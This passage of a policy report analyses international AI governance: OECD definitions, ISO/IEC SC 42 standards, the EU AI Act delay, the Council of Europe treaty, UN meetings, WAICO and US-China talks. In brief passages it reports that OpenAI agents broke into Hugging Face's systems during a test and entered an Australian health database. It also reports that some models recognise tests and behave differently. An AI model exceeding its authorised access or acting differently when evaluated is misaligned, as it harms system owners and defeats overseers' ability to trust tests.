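Vij and colleagues offered developers specific advice, such as training and testing models on material originally written in the languages they support. Developers could follow this advice without a rule requiring it, and the annotated examples should help. To find out whether any did, researchers would have to compare later versions of Mistral's and Google's models on the same prompts.

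The Network's clearest link to law is in its July 2026 guide, which notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers' tests to be valid and reproducible. An evaluator could use the guide to help meet that requirement, which would give the Network's advice some practical effect in Europe.

Members agree that others should be able to replicate a test, and they expect common methods to make results easier to compare, but they have not promised to accept each other's results. Accepting them would be a much larger step, because a government would be relying on another country's institute when deciding whether to allow a product at home. The Singaporean and South Korean results suggest that this might already be reasonable for some narrow safety questions, if both sides first agree on the tasks and the grading.

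### Two scientific assessments

Two international groups also try to give governments a common account of the evidence on AI. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, grew out of the Bletchley summit. According to ITU, experts from 33 countries and major intergovernmental organisations wrote the 2025 edition. The UN's scientific panel has a broader political base. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) traces the panel to the same General Assembly resolution that set up the UN Global Dialogue.

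| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | The 2023 British summit | A UN General Assembly resolution of 2025 |
| Authors | Independent experts under one chair | 40 experts |
| Subject | Risks of general-purpose AI and ways to reduce them | AI's opportunities, risks and impacts |
| Latest edition | Second full report, February 2026 | Preliminary report, July 2026 |
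| Policy advice | Makes no specific recommendations | The resolution asks for "non-prescriptive" reports |

The Safety Report has a more developed body of evidence, but the panel can address governments that did not attend the Bletchley summit. Neither can impose requirements on developers. This limit is deliberate, because governments that disagree about regulation may still accept the same summary of the science.

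The 2026 Safety Report warns that pre-release tests often fail to predict how a model behaves in use, partly because some models can recognise a test. The Network's reviewers had seen signs of the same problem. This shared evidence could persuade governments not to treat a good test result as proof of safety.

There is less evidence that policymakers use the assessments. ITU calls the 2025 Safety Report a scientific foundation for standards and informed policy, but in that passage it names no standard or policy that changed because of the report. When Andy Burnham argued for the Manchester Compact, the evidence he read to MPs was a letter from Britain's own institute. National advisers may well rely on the international reports when they write such letters, but that influence would be hard to trace.

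### How warnings travelled in 2026

A yearly assessment is too slow for an emergency, when governments need to know within hours or days that something has gone wrong. The OECD published a common framework for reporting AI incidents in February 2025. It has 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, including what happened, who suffered harm and what kind of system was involved. Countries that used it could compare their records. But using it is voluntary, and it does not establish an emergency contact in each country or set a deadline for warning other governments.

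The OECD also runs a monitor that counts incidents in news reports. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh cite its figures, which rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. Some of that increase must reflect growing press interest in AI. The monitor helps spot patterns, but it can only record an event after journalists learn of it.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, during a cybersecurity test. METR, a private evaluator, published an independent investigation in August, and California sued OpenAI in November, as the Los Angeles Times reported. The public record does not establish which governments were warned or when, and it shows no role for the Network, the OECD or the UN. Officials may have warned one another privately.

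More is known about the second case. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the American government first. According to the news site The Record, the United States then briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The warning passed from one country to the other through national security agencies, and no AI forum appears to have been involved.

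Governments that Washington did not brief had to rely on the public statement, which named no algorithms but said that the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers were unaffected. These governments could therefore speed up their move to the newer standards without knowing exactly what was wrong with the old ones.

The cryptographic discovery also fits poorly into systems for reporting incidents. The World Internet Conference, for example, defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system's development, use or failure causes harm. The Hugging Face break-in plausibly meets that definition. In the cryptographic case, the models had done what researchers asked and the companies reported no resulting harm, so a forum that collected only incidents would have had no reason to include it.

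Officials had a good reason to tell few people, because a detailed warning to every government could also reach attackers. A forum could still agree in advance who in each country should receive a warning, how quickly, and how much detail it should contain. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed the 2026 Paris Declaration less than four weeks earlier, but on this point its signatories had agreed only to explore whether such a mechanism would help.

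## How definitions, technical standards and a treaty enter national law

A definition or a testing guide is not binding until a legislature, a regulator or a large customer adopts it. International texts on AI have become law, or come close, by three routes. Legislators have copied a definition from the OECD, European regulators plan to rely on technical standards, and the Council of Europe has a treaty that needs at least four more ratifications to take effect.

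### One definition in several laws

The OECD's member countries approved a revised definition of an AI system in November 2023. It describes a machine-based system that has explicit or implicit objectives and works out from its input what outputs to produce. It gives predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as examples of these outputs, which "can influence physical or virtual environments". The definition adds that systems vary in how autonomous they are and how much they adapt after deployment.

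The 2019 version referred only to "human-defined objectives" and did not list content as a type of output. The revision extended the definition to chatbots and image generators, and to systems whose goals emerged during training and were never written down.

Several legislatures have used one version or the other:

| Text | Compared with the OECD's wording |
|---|---|
| US National AI Initiative Act, 2020 | Nearly identical to the 2019 version |
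| Council of Europe treaty, 2024 | Nearly identical to the 2023 version, but outputs "may" rather than "can" influence environments |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | The same core, but autonomy is part of the test |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | The same core, applied to a "model", without the list of outputs |
| Japan's AI promotion act, 2025 | Its own wording, about technology that stands in for human cognition, inference and judgement |

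The OECD's influence is easiest to trace in the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's 2021 draft defined AI by listing techniques in an annex. The final law instead uses the core of the OECD's definition, and its preamble gives alignment with the work of international organisations as a reason. But the influence probably ran in both directions. Most EU members also belong to the OECD, so Europeans helped to write its definition, and the OECD voted on it a month before EU negotiators reached political agreement on the Act in December 2023.

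A shared definition solves a coordination problem, in which everyone gains from using the same format. A company that sells in Paris and Los Angeles can draw up one list of its AI systems for both places, and regulators can compare their figures.

Sharing a definition of AI doesn't give countries or states the same legal obligations. The definition covers spam filters as well as frontier models, so legislators need a second definition to pick out the models that worry them, and these second definitions differ. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>. A model trained with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would fall into the EU's stricter category and outside California's law, although it would count as AI under both.

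The OECD's AI Principles are harder to find in statutes because they are more general. *The State of Implementation of the OECD AI Principles Four Years On*, the OECD's 2023 review, found national strategies, ethics frameworks, AI-specific laws and supervised trials of new products, and gave examples for each of the ten principles. Governments reported these activities themselves, so the review shows that they were active in the areas the principles cover, but it can't show that the principles were the cause. Canada, for example, launched its national AI strategy in 2017, two years before the principles existed.

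Endorsing the principles also gives a country little say over their wording. Brazil and Egypt adhere to them but don't belong to the OECD, whose members approved the new definition.

### Who writes an SC 42 standard

Technical standards are far more detailed than the OECD's texts, and more countries can help write them. SC 42, the ISO and IEC committee on AI, had 49 participating and 26 observing members in September 2025, up from 31 and 16 in December 2020, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025). About a third were developing countries. The committee had published 40 documents and was working on 61 more.

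A standard normally goes through six stages, which ISO describes as follows:

1. **Proposal.** National bodies vote for three months. A simple majority of participating members must approve the project, and at least five must nominate experts.
2. **Preparation.** A working group of experts writes successive drafts.
3. **Committee.** Participating members comment and vote until they reach consensus.
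4. **Enquiry.** All full ISO members may vote on the draft for three months, and the committee's participating members must.
5. **Approval.** The same members have two months for a final yes-or-no vote.
6. **Publication.** ISO's central secretariat issues the standard.

National bodies nominate most of the experts, who then work as independent specialists rather than delegates. Many are company engineers, and their employers usually pay for their time. Experts who are persistently inactive can be removed from a working group. Under the directives of ISO/IEC (2026), the member that nominated such an expert must then wait a year before reappointing that person to the group.

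Outside organisations with the broader kind of access can also send experts, comment on drafts and propose projects, but they cannot vote. ISO's list of these organisations includes Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks. The OECD has used this access to add its own project to SC 42's programme. The project was probably about reporting AI incidents, since SC 42's new work in 2025 included that subject and the OECD had published its own reporting framework that February.

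Each participating member has one vote, but the members do very unequal shares of the drafting. ISO/IEC JTC 1 listed 19 leadership posts in 2025:

| Country | Posts |
|---|---|
| Ireland | 4 |
| United States | 4 |
| Japan | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 2 |
| Australia, China, France, Italy, South Africa, Switzerland | 1 each |

At least 39 of the 49 participating members therefore held no post. South Africa and Australia got their posts through partner committees that run joint groups with SC 42. Of the 15 posts that SC 42 filled itself, only one, China's, was held outside the rich countries. Wealth and size do not explain every post, since Ireland, with about five million people, led the groups on foundational standards and on trustworthiness.

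Project editors probably have more influence over wording than chairs do, because they turn comments into text. ISO/IEC JTC 1 named the editors whom SC 42 reappointed for 11 projects in October 2020. Britain supplied editors for four projects, Germany and France for two each, and China, India and Japan for one each. None of the editors was American, although an American chaired the committee and the American standards body ran its secretariat.

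These lists show who had the chance to shape a standard. An editor is supposed to record what the group agreed, so holding the post does not guarantee that a country got what it wanted. Counting the comments that were kept would be better evidence, but SC 42's working documents are behind a login. An index that awards a point for participating membership scores Ireland the same as a country that votes yes on every draft without sending an expert.

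### How sixteen countries can block a draft

At the enquiry and approval stages, at least two-thirds of the participating members' votes must be in favour of a draft standard, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against it. ISO and IEC do not count abstentions or negative votes submitted without technical reasons.

Suppose all 49 participating members vote, together with 11 other ISO members. The votes are invented for illustration.

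| | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|
| Participating members in favour | 34 | 33 |
| Participating members against | 15 | 16 |
| Share of participating members in favour | 69.4% | 67.3% |
| Other members in favour | 11 | 11 |
| Share of all 60 votes against | 25.0% | 26.7% |
| Result | Approved | Rejected |

Draft B has the two-thirds majority but fails because of one extra vote against it. Sixteen countries can therefore block a text that the other 44 support, while neither the United States nor China can block one alone.

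Countries can also bargain by rejecting a draft standard. The draft for Microsoft's office document format, ISO/IEC 29500, failed a vote in September 2007. Members then met to deal with the comments and had 30 days to change their votes. According to Quality Digest, the draft passed with 75 per cent of participating members in favour and 14 per cent of all votes against. A country with technical objections that is willing to vote no can get more out of this process than one that supports the draft from the start.

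### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

SC 42's best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning policies, roles and procedures rather than software. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan* (2024) describes this system as something an organisation must establish, maintain and continually improve.

An organisation that wants a certificate must decide which of its activities the management system covers and who is responsible for them. It must assess the risks of its AI and the effects on people, choose controls, and justify leaving out any control the standard lists. It must audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and correct what went wrong. The same requirements apply to a frontier developer and to a hospital that buys a chatbot.

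Outside auditors check whether an organisation meets ISO/IEC 42001. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set requirements for these auditors since July 2025. The auditors examine the organisation's management system and do not have to test any model. ISO/IEC 42001 also lets each organisation choose its own criteria for acceptable risk, so it sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be.

Suppose two certified developers each find that a new model would give real help to someone trying to make a dangerous virus. One judges the risk unacceptable and doesn't release the model. The other records the risk, adds a filter that blocks some requests, and releases it. Both can keep their certificates if they followed their own procedures.

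Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained certification. A customer can infer that someone at the company is responsible for AI risk and that an auditor has looked at the paperwork. That is useful to know about a supplier, but the certificate is very weak evidence that any particular Claude model is safe. SC 42 has since set up a joint group with ISO's committee on conformity assessment to work on schemes for assessing AI systems themselves, which could eventually provide more direct evidence about models.

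### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

A national standards body can publish an ISO document as a national standard, as Britain's often does, but companies don't have to follow it unless a law or contract requires it.

World trade law gives governments a reason to cite international standards. Article 2.4 of the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments to base compulsory technical rules for products on relevant international standards where they exist. A government may depart from a standard only if it would be ineffective or inappropriate for the government's purpose. If a rule follows the standard and serves a legitimate aim such as safety, Article 2.5 presumes that the rule is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

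A voluntary international standard can have force in a trade dispute. The EU once allowed only one species of fish to be sold as preserved sardines, while an international food standard also accepted others under names such as "Pacific sardines". Peru, which exports one of those other species, challenged the EU rule and won on appeal in 2002.

Peru's argument would be harder to repeat for AI. The agreement covers goods, and a model that customers use over the internet is more likely to count as a service, to which different rules apply. A government could also argue that a management standard is an inappropriate way to prevent a catastrophe. A government that lost could stall the ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has lacked a quorum since 2019. Trade law probably discourages officials from writing unusual rules more than it makes them adopt SC 42's standards.

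The EU brings technical standards into law much more directly. Its AI Act places duties on providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The Commission asks the European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards that set out how to meet those duties. If the Commission accepts a standard and publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard. The law then presumes that a provider who follows it has met the duties it covers. A provider may use another method but has to show that it is good enough, so most will probably follow the standard.

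Countries outside Europe can influence these texts through SC 42. Its members have been developing some documents, including two on language processing, in parallel with JTC 21, the European committee on AI. An ISO/IEC JTC 1 roadmap also includes a planned joint ballot with JTC 21 on AI in safety-critical functions, such as those in industrial machinery. An engineer from Japan or China who works on such a draft may therefore improve a text that later helps companies comply with EU law.

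However, this route failed for SC 42's most prominent standard, ISO/IEC 42001. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to run a quality management system. ISO/IEC 42001 fit this requirement less well than it first seemed to, because organisations using it manage risks in light of their own objectives, while the Act is meant to protect other people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Although dozens of countries had taken part in SC 42 when it approved ISO/IEC 42001, the European committee JTC 21 wrote a separate standard for this purpose, prEN 18286, which went out for public comment in October 2025.

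### Late standards and a later law

The Commission originally wanted the harmonised standards by April 2025, but JTC 21 missed the date. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, partly because companies would otherwise have had to comply without standards. The amendment has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
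|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety parts of regulated products, such as machinery | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The wait for standards, which are supposed to help put the law into effect, delayed the law by 16 months in one case and 12 in the other. Making the law wait for standards may also give companies with engineers on the committee an interest in slow work, but the difficulty of the subject is enough to explain the delay. It is hard to write a measurable requirement for protecting fundamental rights, and JTC 21 had about two years to write several standards of this kind.

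A separate part of the Act, on general-purpose models, covers frontier developers. They can rely on the EU's code of practice until a harmonised standard exists, so the EU still had a method for checking their models while the standards were missing.

### How much of SC 42's work concerns frontier risks

Very little of SC 42's published work deals with the most dangerous models. In the year to September 2025 the committee published eight documents: two on data quality, and the others on bias, explainability, environmental sustainability, the benefits of AI, impact assessment and the auditing of management systems. None is specifically about weapons or models that escape human control.

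ISO/IEC TS 8200, from April 2024, covers the "controllability" of automated AI systems, including how to observe a system's state and how to transfer control between a system and a person. It would help the designer of a self-driving vehicle decide when the driver should take over, but it was not designed for a model that hides what it is doing.

Newer projects on incident reporting, risks in generative AI, and testing come closer. In 2024, members were still discussing whether the multi-part testing series should include a standard on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The 2025 roadmap omits that part, as it does two others that were already under way, so work on it has probably begun. The roadmap mentions artificial general intelligence once, as a "potential" topic for one working group in five years or more.

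SC 42's topics partly reflect who attends. The committee serves every industry that uses AI, and far more companies need to know whether their training data are reliable than whether a model could help build a weapon. Frontier developers also have reasons to keep their most sensitive tests out of a document that anyone can buy.

### Whether standards come too late

Critics of technical standards argue that frontier models change faster than committees can write, and SC 42's timetable supports them. In 2024 its members were amending their basic AI vocabulary to add terms for generative AI. A resolution of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) gave this amendment 36 months and set a publication target of 26 October 2026, almost four years after the launch of ChatGPT. OpenAI's leading model was GPT-4 when the 36 months began. By the time they ended, the company had built GPT-6.1 Astra and, as Ray reported,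 cancelled its release.

ISO/IEC 42001 took just as long, appearing 38 months after SC 42 approved the project in October 2020. Drafting and reaching agreement take up most of a normal schedule. The proposal, enquiry and approval votes account for only eight months, so shorter ballots would save little time.

Supporters reasonably answer that a standard can leave out the parts that change quickly. It can specify how to document a test, report uncertainty, protect a model from theft or classify an incident, and these methods should outlast several generations of models. A regulator or an AI safety institute can keep the list of dangerous abilities and the thresholds in a separate document and revise it within weeks. Similarly, under the tanker rules described earlier, inspectors checked for a ballast tank and did not need a new rule for each ship.

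Another option is to write the text elsewhere and bring it to ISO nearly finished. The document-format standard started in another standards body and entered ISO's process through a fast-track vote. The Network's guide to automated testing could in principle do the same. However, countries outside the original drafting group see the text late and can only ask for amendments. Most of SC 42's 49 participating members are not in the Network, so a faster process would give them less influence.

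Neither answer helps while nobody knows what a good test looks like. The Network's members do not follow ISO's procedures, yet they took 20 months from their first meeting to publish detailed guidance on the easiest kind of testing, and they left out studies of whether a model helps people build weapons. In this area, the science takes longer than the committee process. The critics are right that SC 42 should not set danger thresholds, but their argument is much weaker against common rules for records, audits and incident reports, which governments will need whichever model is most capable.

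### What the Council of Europe treaty would add

The third route, a treaty, creates legal duties for states directly. Besides oversight and reporting, the Council of Europe treaty requires each party to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Those measures must include monitoring and documentation. Parties must also consider whether some uses of AI need a ban or a moratorium. People whose rights an AI system significantly affects must be able to complain to an authority and get enough information to contest a decision.

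Article 16 of the treaty comes closest to a coordinated safety standard. It calls for testing before a system's first release and again after significant changes, but only "where appropriate". Each party decides what the test is, what counts as passing and what happens if a system fails. The only reservation the treaty allows lets federal states limit their duties to what their constitutions let the central government do. This could matter in the United States, where California has gone further than the federal government in regulating frontier developers.

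None of this applies to defence, national security or most research, which are exempt. The EU relies on its AI Act for private companies. Its declaration, published with the list of signatures to the Council of Europe treaty, covers companies that sell, supply or use AI systems in the EU. The European Parliament had consented to the treaty by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Two months after ratifying the treaty, the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, which made up much of what it had offered under the treaty. The postponement broke no obligation because the treaty was not in force. If it had been, other parties could have raised the postponement at their conference.

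Of the treaty's 21 signatories, 15 are members of the Council of Europe, five are states outside it, and one is the EU. No EU member state has signed separately. Unless that changes, the three ratifications by Council of Europe members that the treaty needs to enter into force will have to come mainly from those 15, which range from Britain, Norway and Switzerland to Andorra and San Marino. San Marino's ratification would count as much as Britain's, though Britain hosts Google DeepMind and San Marino has no frontier developer.

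Even if the treaty were ratified quickly, it would take years to produce evidence. If four more signatories, three of them member states, ratified on 15 December 2026, the treaty would enter into force on 1 April 2027. The first reports, in a format the parties have yet to choose, would be due by April 2029. Only then could the parties compare what each had done. Amending the treaty would also be slow, because every party must accept an amendment before it takes effect. But the preamble allows for supplementary agreements on specific issues, which a smaller group might accept sooner.

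Governments had more influence over the treaty than over the other two texts, because they negotiated it line by line. The 46 member states of the Council of Europe and the EU took part, as did 11 non-member states, including the United States, Canada and Japan. Euractiv, a Brussels news site, reported in January 2023 that American negotiators had got non-governmental organisations excluded from the drafting sessions, and that the United States wanted the treaty to cover private companies only where a state opted in. The final compromise requires parties to address risks from companies but lets each decide how. A country can shape a treaty considerably without ratifying it, as the United States has done so far.

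A little-noticed clause, Article 25, could matter for frontier models because the treaty's exemption for research does not apply to it. Under Article 25, parties exchange information about AI's significant effects on human rights and democracy, including risks that arise "in research contexts and in relation to the private sector". If a model did something alarming in a laboratory before its release, a party that knew could have a duty to tell the others. The duty applies only "as appropriate", has no deadline, and would not bind the American government unless it ratified the treaty.

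## UN bodies, China's new organisation and the countries without leading AI developers

The United States and China host most of the world's frontier developers but have only two of the 193 votes in the UN General Assembly. Even if the other 191 members agreed on a limit for dangerous models, developers could ignore it, because Assembly resolutions on such matters are not binding. The UN Security Council can impose duties on every state, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions.

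Wide membership can still be useful in other ways. Each government decides which AI systems its hospitals, banks and ministries may buy, so a rule shared by many governments could affect a developer abroad. Such a rule has to be specific, though, and the largest forums have so far produced very little specific text. Wide membership can also let governments that cannot test models themselves work from the same evidence as those that can, and give a country harmed by a model from elsewhere a place to complain.

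### Two days in Geneva

The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said that the UN Global Dialogue "gives every country a seat at the table" (ITU, *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI*, 2026). The ambassadors of Estonia and El Salvador, who co-chaired the first session on 6 and 7 July 2026, counted more than 1,500 written submissions and 24 side events (United Nations, *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). Aneja and Gupta (2026) report in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that over half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa.

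CADE puts attendance at more than 60 ministers and 1,000 organisations, as well as the 163 national delegations. The Estonian co-chair gave higher totals in his closing speech, including 4,200 participants and nearly 170 states, but he was counting registrations, and some of the people who registered probably did not attend. Aneja and Gupta describe the United States as outside or on the edge of the event, although Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that the US sent working-level officials.

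Delegations read statements in plenary sessions, and smaller groups discussed four themes: AI's opportunities, gaps in access and capacity, safety, and human rights. The schedule was tight. On the last afternoon, a co-chair gave each person reporting back from the groups two minutes, according to the United Nations transcript, *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*.

Governments and everyone else wanted different things from the meeting. In the consultations beforehand, according to Brookings, governments ranked capacity-building first, while nearly every other group of participants ranked safety first. The governments' priorities are easier to find in the co-chairs' summary. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which the co-chairs saw views converging:

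- AI could do much for development, if governments weigh its risks and countries build capacity as well as gaining access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still shape which countries can develop and govern AI.
- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter throughout the life of an AI system.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring governments and others together.

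None of the four areas mentions a danger threshold, a test or a duty to report incidents, although delegations had discussed such things. The Estonian co-chair said in closing that participants in the safety sessions had returned to the idea of a shared minimum baseline and common technical standards, but there was evidently too little agreement to include it. According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, civil society groups had also asked for red lines, including bans on social scoring and on AI that makes biological or nuclear threats worse. None of the four areas includes a red line.

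Aneja and Gupta argue that researchers and campaigners had already documented most of the harms discussed in Geneva, so the world needs action more than another place to talk. The UN has no authority to turn the discussion into enforceable commitments. They also fault the Dialogue for rarely naming the companies and governments responsible for those harms. Their criticism is fair, though two days was too short to write rules. In January the Center on International Cooperation, a research centre at New York University, had proposed six outcomes spread over the first two Dialogues in its *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026). They included a framework for evaluating frontier AI and a mechanism for making national rules work together. All of these now depend on the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

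The New York session may also be the last. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes a yearly event, but experts at a Brookings meeting in July pointed out that the current mandate covers only one more session.

### The Dialogue of Dialogues

The most distinctive idea to come out of Geneva is the "Dialogue of Dialogues". This was the title of a plenary session, but the British think tank Chatham House treats the idea as a proposal for how the UN should work. Its paper *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes a UN that would link existing initiatives instead of creating a regulator above them. Small coalitions would each work on a shared problem, such as detecting deepfakes or pooling computing power, and other countries could adopt the results. An online Partnerships Hub, which opened with the Geneva Dialogue, would help partners find one another.

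Chatham House acknowledges that this approach cannot constrain the United States or China. It expects the main benefit to be technical, because a developer in a smaller country could show that it meets several countries' rules without paying for a separate certificate in each.

It also compares the approach to that of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), but this comparison is too favourable. ICAO adopts detailed standards and audits whether governments can enforce them, and other countries may bar airlines from a country with poor audit results. The Dialogue of Dialogues is for now more like a directory with a yearly conference, because it has no standards or auditors of its own.

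### The Security Council meeting of September 2026

France held the Security Council's presidency in September 2026 and called a ministerial meeting on frontier AI for 23 September. Britain had convened the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and the United States the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes France's meeting as the first specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control.

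France argued that AI falls within the Council's responsibility for peace and security because it makes expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics, which added to the case for the meeting.

Four outsiders briefed the Council: Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Bengio wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. OpenAI's Sam Altman also asked for fast incident reporting, as well as common standards for measuring what models can do. Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such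 as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways for states to verify claims about frontier models.

The governments disagreed more than the experts did, as 尚 and 谭 reported in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026). The French foreign minister wanted countries to write rules together within the UN. Britain stressed transparency from companies and better preparation for accidents. China called for unity and equal attention to development and security. Michael Kratsios, the American delegate and director of the White House's science and technology office, said that rapid progress was no reason to pause. Russia's representative thought that each state should decide its own controls on AI.

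The United States and Russia both opposed international control of AI, and either could veto a binding resolution. The meeting was valuable for what speakers said on the record. Altman told the Council that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can be kept safe. Journalists and legislators can now ask OpenAI for that evidence, though nobody at the UN has the job of doing so.

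Guterres went further when he addressed the Council on 24 November. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he called for common baselines for frontier systems, common methods of verifying risks, and eventually a multilateral framework with independent oversight. His term ends on 31 December 2026. Chatham House notes that his successor cannot abolish the UN Global Dialogue, which the General Assembly created, but could give it less attention.

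### What WAICO offers and lacks

China has responded to the problem of exclusion by setting up its own organisation, WAICO. Judging by the breakdown in AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026), the first 29 signatories were China, twelve other Asian countries, ten African countries, Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. The agreement commits WAICO to the purposes of the UN Charter, and Guterres attended the signing. As of November, only China had ratified the agreement, so it was not yet in force.

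According to Xinhua, WAICO aims to promote international cooperation so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". But it has no inspectorate, and a member that hosted a frontier developer would not have to restrain that developer. WAICO's role in aligning members' technical standards could one day extend to safety tests.

China presents itself as a partner that helps other countries build their own AI, in contrast to an exclusive club. This appeals to governments that had no part in Western-led forums, and China can offer them capable models, which its companies publish for anyone to download. But one suggestion at the Brookings meeting was that China has helped countries more through these free models than through diplomacy. If so, a country can get the main benefit without joining WAICO, and membership has to offer something extra, such as training or computing power. At the same Shanghai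 conference, China's planning agency released an action plan for AI cooperation in eight areas, including computing and security governance, which might eventually provide some of these extras.

Speakers at that meeting said WAICO was more of an optics exercise than a set of clear commitments, and that it had no Western members and few African ones. Their first point is a reasonable reading of the agreement so far. The remark about Africa needs qualifying, because ten African countries made up about a third of the original signatories, though less than a fifth of the continent's states.

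### The American position

American officials have objected to UN control of AI in much the same terms for over a year. In September 2025 Kratsios told the Security Council that the UN would not dictate American AI policy, a statement Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* describes approvingly. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026 he said, "We totally reject global governance of AI", arguing that AI cannot lead to a better future under "bureaucracies and centralised control" (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). At the Council in September 2026 he warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

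His alternative is "real AI sovereignty", as the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) calls it. Other countries would buy American technology and use it for their own ends, without a world body telling them how. His objection is to central control and does not rule out working with other governments. The United States leads Pax Silica, a non-binding initiative to secure supplies of chips, minerals and AI. By June 2026 it had 24 signatories, and 34 other countries had joined the United States in a separate statement favouring growth in AI.

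This position has a serious argument behind it, since a global regulator could delay useful medical or scientific systems, and its members would include governments that use AI to watch their own citizens. Its weak point is the promise of sovereignty, because a country that relies on American models needs to be sure of getting them. Brookings reports that many Pax Silica signatories wanted reassurance about access after the American government delayed the release of Anthropic's Fable 5.

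### Direct talks between Washington and Beijing

The most important agreement of September 2026 may be one that Xi Jinping and Donald Trump made outside any forum. During Xi's state visit to Washington, they agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Economic officials had already discussed sharing early warnings of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

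ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely. The White House wrote "SI", for "super intelligence", where the Chinese text had "AI", and promised the next exchange "by November", where China promised it "in November". Neither passage defines an incident or sets a time limit for reporting one. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although some experts thought such working groups could stop problems from escalating.

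*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the launch of the dialogue in November. The two governments have not published any result. If the dialogue works, its best outcomes may stay secret, because incidents that the two governments contain early do not make the news. A participation index would not count the dialogue, because neither country joined a forum or endorsed a multilateral text.

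Other governments have reason to welcome the channel, and Romania's delegate in Geneva had already praised the talks between the leading AI powers. But the two governments have not promised to pass warnings on to them. Australia, whose health database an American company's agent entered, would have to rely on Washington to tell it separately.

### Whether rival forums split standards

WAICO and Pax Silica look like the start of two blocs, and several people at the Brookings meeting worried that together they would make governments see AI governance as a choice between two sides. So far the two barely compete on safety, because Pax Silica deals mostly with supply chains, WAICO has not started work, and neither has issued a safety test that the other could contradict.

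Some countries also take part in more than one group. Kazakhstan has joined Pax Silica and signed the WAICO agreement. El Salvador joined Pax Silica less than two weeks before its ambassador co-chaired the UN Global Dialogue. These countries can pass documents and ideas between groups, but only if the same officials attend both or the officials who attend each one talk to each other. If two groups ever issued conflicting rules, the countries in both would be affected first, because their companies would have to test everything twice or choose which rules to follow.

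China and the United States also still help to write the same technical standards through SC 42. Participants at the Brookings meeting said that Chinese AI law uses the International AI Safety Report's categories of risk (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) and that these categories are shaping further work in China on tracking risks. This is an observation from a discussion, not a clause-by-clause comparison, but it is some of the better evidence that a shared scientific assessment can influence rules in a country outside the Network.

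A split is more likely over AI agents, for which standards hardly exist yet. Brookings reports concern that the two countries will adopt different ones. Agreeing on a common format becomes much more expensive once companies have built products around another, so whether the countries agree in the next few years probably matters more than how many rival organisations there are.

### What taking part costs a small government

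To follow the main meetings in the summer of 2026, a government needed people in Washington on 25 and 26 June for Pax Silica, in Geneva from 6 to 10 July for the UN events, and in Shanghai from 17 to 20 July for the World AI Conference.

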